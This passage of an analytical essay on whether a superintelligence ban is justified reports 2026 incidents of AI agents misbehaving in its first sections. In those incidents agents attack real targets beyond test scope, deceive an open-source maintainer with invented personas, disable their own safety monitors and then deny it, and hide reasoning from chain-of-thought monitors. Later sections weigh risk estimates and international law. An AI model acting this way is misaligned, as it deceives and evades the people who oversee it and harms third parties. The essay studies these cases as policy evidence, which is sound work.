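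People therefore caused much of this failure, but the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and did not stop. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems.
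- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and ended its attack, after scanning about 9,000 other targets.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but it rightly says that three cases without experimental controls cannot establish a trend. Six in 141,006 is also not a good estimate of how often Claude misbehaves when it can, because Anthropic did not say how many of the runs had a working internet connection. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

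AISI, by contrast, had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

These runs were not independent, though. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, which left public instructions that later agents found and used. In the worst sequence, this agent tried to deceive people, whereas the Hugging Face agents had tried to deceive a scoring program. It tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look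 harmless.

Flaws in the test partly explain the agents' misbehavior. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable by permitted means, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior"; in folklore, genies grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

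AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public was suspicious and opened one file only in an isolated environment. Staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI concedes that in several cases human vigilance prevented harm that no technical barrier would have stopped.

### Failures in ordinary work

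A defender of current methods can fairly say that these tests asked for hacking and removed the usual protections. After the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which its model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also hadn't run its monitors on the tests. A later trial on the records showed that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. On this account, OpenAI had the tools for control but failed to use them.

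Two cases in October are harder to explain that way, because they arose in everyday programming at OpenAI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent instructed not to send chat messages took this as permission to turn off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI could not say whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring. In November it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but never ran them.

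Nobody knows how common loss-of-control incidents are. Hindustan Times cites a British research centre that counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 340 in all. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 across the major developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 at that company alone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote of tens of thousands of security incidents under investigation. These figures cannot all measure the same thing. They also rise when more people use agents and when more people look for failures, so they are weak evidence of whether control is getting worse.

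### Monitoring is becoming less dependable

OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the Hugging Face agents depends on *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A separate monitoring system reads this text together with the model's actions and raises an alert if it detects signs of cheating or sabotage. The text helps only as long as it reflects what the model is going to do.

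Written reasoning has become a weaker guide with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. Forkast puts the model's score for controlling its reasoning at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. Forkast calls this an improvement, but it makes the model harder to oversee. The model's documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor it, a phrase highlighted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

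Other evidence is more reassuring. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. The company also found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That comparison is limited evidence of better behavior, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning will raise fewer flags if the model leaves more incriminating material out of it, even if the model behaves no better. The monitor also sees the model's actions, so the improvement may well be real, but the number of flags does not measure its size.

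Part of the concern is about Astra's design. It uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies, which they expected to copy the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company to lead in setting an industry standard on the matter.

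In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than its predecessor in some tests. The model also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results reveal very little about how it behaves elsewhere. thezvi is a severe critic of OpenAI's safety plans, but still thinks that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

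### Invention and self-improvement

The Hugging Face agents devised methods that no human had specified. They found and combined previously unknown security flaws, divided the work among themselves, and developed rules for pausing a shared operation. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and similar lapses, which took much less ingenuity.

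People had set the aim in all these tests, even when a model invented the method. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. A Hugging Face employee who studied one of OpenAI's agents similarly told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things".

The message board, however, suggests that some agents were not simply maximising their own scores. Some abandoned their exercises to collect passwords and access for the group. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work in teams. Even so, nobody had assigned these agents the aim of helping the group, and hundreds of them acted on it for days.

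In mathematics, by contrast, an AI system can show great ingenuity without choosing its own aims. thezvi mentions, but has not assessed, a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof holds, it would be an extraordinary piece of invention, but the system would not have chosen the problem, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859.

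The evidence on recursive self-improvement is thinner. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, states that no model in that family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. By November, OpenAI had judged that GPT-6.2 Astra reached it, and Astra was the first model at that level that the company had released to the public. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, "High" meant that a model helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The next level, "Critical", required fully automated research, or several months of progress at about five times the 2024 pace.

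So the company's answer changed from "no" to "yes" in about four months, but the question was only about useful assistance. Its judgement is about what the model can do, not how much faster research now goes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also treats the full loop as something still to be prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that everything is happening faster and proposes speed limits to stop "full recursive self-improvement". A feedback loop that runs without people is therefore still a forecast.

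### Unreliable control is not yet lost control

The incidents show that current methods are unreliable, and scale makes this worse. If a safeguard works 9,999 times out of 10,000, a company that launches 50,000 agents should still expect about five failures. In July a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined it within hours. Even a very low failure rate for each agent is not enough when there are many agents and others can join one that fails.

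Whether anyone has lost control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Hindustan Times also reports that a United Nations scientific panel sets the threshold at humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The Hugging Face incident arguably met that test from 8 to 19 July. It did not meet the stricter definition of Bengio, Clare and colleagues, under which regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI regained control by stopping the runs and locking the model away, and the weeks of delay and the great deal of engineering involved were far from extremely costly.

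Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities to undermine human control. Part of that judgement now needs revising, because agents have since carried out plans over several days, broken into well-defended systems, coordinated in their hundreds and tampered with records. But Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment, though OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs for the sake of a test score. None of these incidents shows an agent staying in operation against a determined effort to shut it down, which a permanent loss of control would require.

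One can read the failures of 2026 as proof that people can still correct AI agents. They noticed the failures, stopped the agents, published what had gone wrong and changed their procedures. OpenAI now requires the kind of monitoring that was missing in July, and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Amodei argues that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, developers can learn from failures as small as these and reduce the risk.

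The timing of the corrections supports a more pessimistic reading of the evidence. On 20 July OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described how the company had caught unexpected behaviour in a long-running model, paused access and added safeguards. The same day, its investigators connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the main break-in had ended. Luck also helped detection, because the agents were conspicuous. They overloaded a server, filled a message board with their plans and wrote down their doubts.

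More capable agents may leave fewer traces. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, suggested in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories responded by locking down their systems while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind.

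The two readings match on the present but differ on whether detection can keep up. The evidence on that question is mixed, since Astra appears to behave better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor. The better behaviour would be more credible if people outside the company had confirmed it.

 

Some of that confirmation may come from four outside organisations. ITPro reports that OpenAI has given them deep access to its models and internal systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run of this kind. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

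## Is the risk large enough to justify a ban?

People accept some chance of disaster from nearly every technology they use, so the possibility of AI escaping human control is not enough on its own to justify a ban. Scher and colleagues base their case on comparing a 10% chance of extinction, which they take as a common expert estimate, with the much rarer and less deadly accidents that the nuclear industry guards against.

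American nuclear rules roughly support the contrast. Under a benchmark that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission derived from its 1986 safety goals, a reactor's chance of a large early release of radioactive material should be below 1 in 100,000 per year. Over a 60-year working life, that comes to 0.06%, or about 1/170 of 10%. In 2005, a group of UN agencies and governments projected that the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. Other estimates are several times higher, but human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, two million times as many as the 2005 projection.

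However, the world has more than 400 reactors. If each only just met the benchmark, the chance of a large release somewhere within 60 years would be about one in five. Societies therefore tolerate chances above 10% when the harm is limited and the survivors can respond, but no nuclear regulator would license a reactor with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

The 10% for AI is also a different kind of estimate, because it is based on people's opinions. Nuclear engineers calculate their figures from the failure records of pumps, valves and power supplies, and can check them against thousands of reactor-years of operation.

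### What researchers estimate

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. In its general question, quoted in Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the group asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered this question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

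AI Impacts published the next round of its survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and that 2,052 replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

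These results support a weaker claim than the one Scher and colleagues make. The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher who answered 10% might think extinction much less likely. Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than those who did. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026.

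The respondents also did not call for a ban. When asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Someone can consistently think a disaster has a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes, but a group with these views is not united behind prohibition.

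Estimates are lower when the question is narrower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A ban would address the rapid scenario. Even in that scenario, the same experts would presumably give a figure below 10% for extinction, because their estimate includes catastrophes that most people survive.

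Individual estimates vary much more. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton calling a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an OpenAI employee who reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. When a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors at one university answered between 60% and 80%. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give a figure.

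Experts can look more united than they are because the figure "10%" turns up so often. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% if developers add no further safeguards. But that study counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cause that much damage in dollars. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. He warns that they are probably repeating their training data, which includes the surveys.

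### Can anyone know the probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster needs either past cases, such as an insurer's records of car crashes, or a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and there is no such theory to predict what one would do. Estimates of the risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and giving them as percentages makes them look more precise than they are.

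A good record on elections or wars doesn't solve this problem, because scoring methods barely penalize exaggeration about rare events. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a disaster has a true chance of 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%, the forecast is a hundred times too high, but the exaggeration adds only about 0.0001 to the forecaster's average penalty. By comparison, someone who answers 50% to every question gets a penalty of 0.25. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without the scores revealing it.

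Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. In their view, a liberal state that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they could reasonably accept, and one group's guess about extinction is not such a reason.

Critics are right that these estimates are imprecise, and nobody could show that 10% is a better estimate than 3%. Kauk notes that in an earlier forecasting tournament, the estimates of specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) differed by roughly a factor of ten. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across different wordings. The researcher who has led all four rounds of the survey replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made it look less robust than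 it is. Even if so, a well-run survey measures researchers' beliefs, which could all be wrong.

However, the lack of a reliable estimate of the risk is not an argument for going ahead. A company that builds superintelligence acts as if the risk were small, and it has no better basis for that judgement than its critics have for theirs. Hinton said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and concluded that people should be cautious.

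Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose an official cannot decide between an expert who puts the risk at 20% and one who puts it at practically zero. If she thinks they are equally likely to be right, she should treat the risk as about 10%. For her estimate to fall below 1%, she would have to be more than 95% sure that the pessimist was wrong.

This reasoning lets anyone with an alarming estimate delay any technology. In 2008 people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. AI developers have no comparable reassurance. The incidents of 2026, in which agents broke out of tests and falsified records, also give the worry some basis in observed behaviour. That justifies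 taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

### Precaution on both sides

The usual rule for acting without reliable probabilities is the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures to prevent it. This version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. A stronger version, which the Statement on Superintelligence follows, forbids an activity until its backers have shown that it is safe.

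In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. A regulator who holds back a new drug until its safety is certain protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Since approving the drug and withholding it could each kill people, a rule against risking lives forbids both. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, usually the less vivid ones.

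In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) makes the same kind of objection to a ban. Responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive. Scher and colleagues concede that a ban has dangers too, so calling either option cautious does not show that it is the better choice.

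Sunstein also developed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm, in that book and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them, regulators can choose the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. He adds that regulators must still consider what the precaution costs and check that it doesn't create a catastrophic risk of its own.

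At first sight, maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favours a moratorium. The worst result of building superintelligence is that everyone dies. The worst result of waiting ten years seems to be that many people die of diseases superintelligence would have cured, after which humanity can still build it. A permanent ban would do worse than a moratorium under this rule, because it would give up those cures forever.

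But waiting could also end in extinction, for example through a war over enforcement or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI would have stopped. If extinction is a possible result of both options, they tie under maximin. Choosing between them then requires judging which is more likely to end in extinction, and maximin was supposed to avoid such judgments of probability. Sunstein's principle therefore supports a moratorium only if people can at least say that extinction is less likely with one than without it.

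### How long a delay is worth

A rough calculation can identify which of the unknown quantities matter most. The numbers here are illustrative, not forecasts. Delay saves more lives than it costs if

*q*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *bT*

where

- *q* is the chance that the ban holds,
- *p*₀ is the risk of extinction without a delay, and *p*₁ the risk with one,
- *L* is the number of lives at stake,
- *b* is the number of lives that the technology would save each year,
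- *T* is the length of the delay in years.

Suppose that the ban is certain to hold, that delay cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, that 8 billion lives are at stake, and that superintelligence would save 30 million lives a year. Cutting the risk then saves an expected 400 million lives, which is 5% of 8 billion. Each year of delay means 30 million lives not saved, so the delay saves more lives than it loses only if it lasts less than about 13 years. If the risk falls by only one percentage point, the expected gain is 80 million lives, and the delay has to be shorter than three years.

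| Risk falls from 10% to | Lives saved per year by the technology | Chance the ban holds | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 million | 100% | 13 years |
| 9% | 30 million | 100% | 2.7 years |
| 5% | 30 million | 50% | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 62 million | 100% | 6.5 years |
| 5% | 3 million | 100% | 133 years |
| 0% (nobody ever builds it) | 30 million | 100% | 27 years |

The figure of 62 million is the maximum, because Bostrom puts the number of people who die each day at 170,000, or about 62 million a year, and no technology can save more people than would otherwise die. Even 30 million is a high estimate, since it would require preventing almost half of all deaths from the first year, before anyone has had time to test the treatments and build the clinics. *b* should also include only the lives that superintelligence would save beyond those that AI still legal under a ban could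 save. If ordinary medical AI could find most of the same cures a little later, *b* might be closer to 3 million.

Dividing both sides of the formula by *L* and *T* shows how fast the risk must fall for delay to be worthwhile. If the ban is certain to hold and *b* is 30 million, the risk must fall by more than 0.375 percentage points a year on average. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting level of risk. Waiting would be justified for a 2% risk that researchers could eliminate in three years, but not for a 10% risk that stayed at 10% however long they worked.

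The argument from a 10% risk is incomplete, because the size of the danger justifies a temporary ban only if people can use the time to reduce it. Advocates need to show that research on controlling AI would make good progress during the ban, even though nobody could build the most advanced systems to study them.

If the research made no progress, the alternative would be never to build superintelligence. That would remove the entire 10% risk, but the last row of the table shows that the lives forgone would exceed the gain after 27 years. A permanent ban passes this test only if the risk is much higher than 10% or the benefits are much smaller.

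The formula also includes the full loss from waiting even when the ban fails, which is a debatable assumption. It fits a case in which law-abiding countries wait for years while another country builds in secret. If the ban collapsed in its first month, the loss would be close to zero. A failed ban might also increase the danger, if it put the least careful developer in the lead.

Economists have used this kind of calculation before. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) imagines a parent who cannot stop science from making engineered pandemics possible but can delay this by a year. It then looks for the annual risk of death at which the parent would be indifferent between delaying science and letting it go ahead. The method shows how large the risk would have to be to change the decision, but it can't estimate the risk itself.

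### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Counting years of life instead of lives makes the case for waiting much weaker. Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

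(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. In his models, launching advanced AI becomes less dangerous as safety research advances, but people keep dying of other causes during the delay. The best delay is usually less than ten years. If safety research is very slow, it is generally better to launch sooner, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The exception is when the risk is very high and hardly falls, in which case the best option in his model is never to launch.

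He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to work with. He therefore prefers that they reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying the system widely. He warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

One of his simplifications exaggerates the harm of a short wait. The model gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years they have left. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, about three times the real number. The real number is lower because most people are young enough to have little chance of dying soon. With no discounting of the future and a 10% risk, another year's delay is worthwhile in the model only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2.2 percentage points. With the real death rate, that threshold falls to about 0.6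 percentage points.

Adding up years of life would also justify deals that few people would accept, such as one that killed 96% of humanity and gave the remaining 4% 1,400 years each. Bostrom partly addresses this problem by giving extra years less weight as life gets longer, which lengthens the best delay somewhat. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse counting only existing people's interests as his view all things considered, but regards it as one element of a more complicated ethics. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

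The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to accept the risk, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for 8 billion people. Bostrom acknowledges that their interests conflict, since old and sick people have reason to want an early launch and young, healthy people have less to lose by waiting. The Statement's demand for "strong public buy-in" addresses this problem, which can't be solved by calculating average life expectancy.

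Bostrom's analysis counts against the moratorium that Scher and colleagues have in mind, which could last decades, but it does not support an unrestricted race either. His plan depends on developers stopping just when they have the most valuable technology in history ready to use. Competing companies are unlikely to do that unless somebody can make them.

### When future generations count

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have been born later. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that is as bad as killing living people, but counting future people would justify much longer delays. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for another thousand years, the number of lives at stake would rise from 8 billion to about 138 billion. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% would then justify a delay of 230 years instead of 13. If humanity could survive for a million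 years, almost any delay that made extinction less likely would be worth the lives lost during it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if future people count, but his 2026 paper leaves the effect on future people for later work.

The deaths that a delay fails to prevent then matter much less than the other ways humanity might end. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other dangers combined, and to raise it otherwise.

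In a Forecasting Research Institute panel, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, at 10% from AI and 15% from all causes if AI progress is rapid. That leaves about five percentage points for everything else, or less than a tenth of a point a year. This is only a rough guide, because subtracting medians is imprecise and such a catastrophe is not extinction. On figures like these, a year's delay would lower the total risk if it reduced the danger from AI by as little as a tenth of a percentage point. That threshold is much lower than the 0.375 points needed when only present lives count, but few governments give people not yet born nearly as much weight as it assumes.

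## Does international law allow a ban before the harm has happened?

States can ban almost anything by treaty, whether or not it has caused harm. The main exception is that a treaty is void if it conflicts with one of the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the prohibition of genocide. A ban on superintelligence would not conflict with any of these rules, so governments could sign one without first proving that loss of control is likely.

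Governments are equally free to refuse a ban, so lawyers who want action ask whether existing legal duties push governments towards one. These lawyers mostly rely on the duty to prevent harm to other countries and on the precautionary principle, both of which developed mainly in environmental law.

### The duty to prevent harm to other countries

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, Canada, damaged farmland in the United States. The tribunal that settled the dispute ruled in 1941 that a state may not let fumes from its territory seriously injure another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Under a similar rule for AI, a government would not have to act until the damage was done.

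The law has since become stricter. In a July 2025 opinion on what states must do about climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that states must act to prevent significant environmental harm even where none has yet occurred, as long as there is a risk of it. Whether the risk is big enough depends on the probability and severity of the harm, taken together. That test helps advocates of a ban, because even a small chance of human extinction would weigh heavily.

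The duty is one of *due diligence*, so a state must make a proper effort but need not succeed. It must pass laws, enforce them against private companies as well as public bodies, assess the risks of planned projects, and warn other states that might be harmed. If the same duty covered AI, the United States would have to supervise OpenAI and Anthropic, study what their next models might do, and consult other governments about the dangers, but it would not automatically have to ban anything.

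It is doubtful that the duty covers AI. The judges were dealing with environmental harm, and an AI system could seize power without causing any. A broader rule comes from a case about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. This rule covers much more than pollution, but it is hard to show that a government "knowingly" allowed a disaster that many experts thought would never happen.

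The evidence is also weaker for AI than for climate change. The judges, who called the climate risk "indisputably established", could rely on decades of reports by the UN's panel of climate scientists. The nearest equivalent for AI is the report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, who judged that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. A lawyer could cite the incidents of 2026 to argue that the risk is plausible, but it remains disputed.

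Even on climate, the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion requires states only to make good-faith efforts to act together, not to conclude treaties. Those efforts may have to include new treaty obligations if the existing ones are no longer adequate. By analogy, a government that refused even to discuss the dangers of AI might break the law, while one that negotiated in good faith and then rejected a ban probably would not. The matter would also be hard to take to court, since advisory opinions are not binding and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

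### How much legal force precaution has

The precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures to protect the environment, and states are to apply it "according to their capabilities". The declaration is also not a treaty. But the International Court of Justice has given the principle some weight. It agreed with an earlier ruling by the UN's law of the sea tribunal that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The judges used precaution to decide what other duties require, however, so it has no effect where no such duty applies.

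*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), published before the climate opinion, makes a more ambitious argument. It points out that precaution has spread from environmental treaties to agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and that EU judges have extended it to public health. It concludes that precaution is now a general principle of international law which, together with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The paper quotes Vanuatu's ambassador, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when some governments at the 1991 climate negotiations wanted to wait for conclusive evidence.

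They also cite authorities who disagree with them. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. Appeal judges at the World Trade Organization held in 1998 that the principle still had no authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law.

The most difficult case for the Statement on Superintelligence is a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. In 2010 the International Court of Justice refused to accept that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof, as the Statement does. Druzin and colleagues think the reversal makes sense for AI because developers have most of the relevant information, but they acknowledge that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support.

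States can still reverse the burden of proof by agreement, and have done so. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, governments that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life. A treaty on superintelligence could include a similar rule if states agreed to it.

The right to life avoids one of these problems, because it protects people rather than the environment. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights used the precautionary principle to support its finding that Romania had not properly assessed the dangers of an industrial site, but a cyanide spill had already taken place there. The UN Human Rights Committee went further in its 2018 guidance on the right to life, where it took the view that states should not develop autonomous weapons unless their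 use has been established as lawful. The guidance is not binding, and China has never ratified the covenant it interprets.

Even if precaution applies to AI, it may not require a ban. Martin and Kelly (2025), in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, argue that precaution "surely" applies to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. But the treaty they propose would regulate the conditions in which companies develop such systems, and require reports and inspections. They compare this to the rules for laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens, which allow research to continue behind several layers of protection. Anyone arguing from precaution to prohibition must also show that such protections would fail, which is premise 4 of the argument for a ban.

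The precautionary principle is more useful to governments that have already decided to act. Suppose the European Union banned services running on a superintelligent system, and an American company complained that this broke trade rules. Druzin and colleagues note that the principle can help justify a restriction when the science is uncertain, but it does not release a state from its trade obligations.

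### What states have banned before

Earlier bans do not oblige anyone to adopt a new one, but they do show what reasons governments have found good enough.

| Instrument | What it covers | Ground | Was anyone already using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping germs and toxins without a peaceful justification | Using them would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" | Yes, Japan did in the Second World War |
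| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | Hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe | Possible extreme harm to human welfare | Partly: the United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making and consuming listed chemicals that destroy ozone | Precaution, to protect health and the environment | Yes, in fridges and spray cans everywhere |
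| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring laser weapons designed to blind people permanently | Excessive suffering | No confirmed use in battle |
| UN declaration on human cloning, 2005 (not binding) | A request that states prohibit all human cloning | Human dignity and the protection of human life | No known cloned person |

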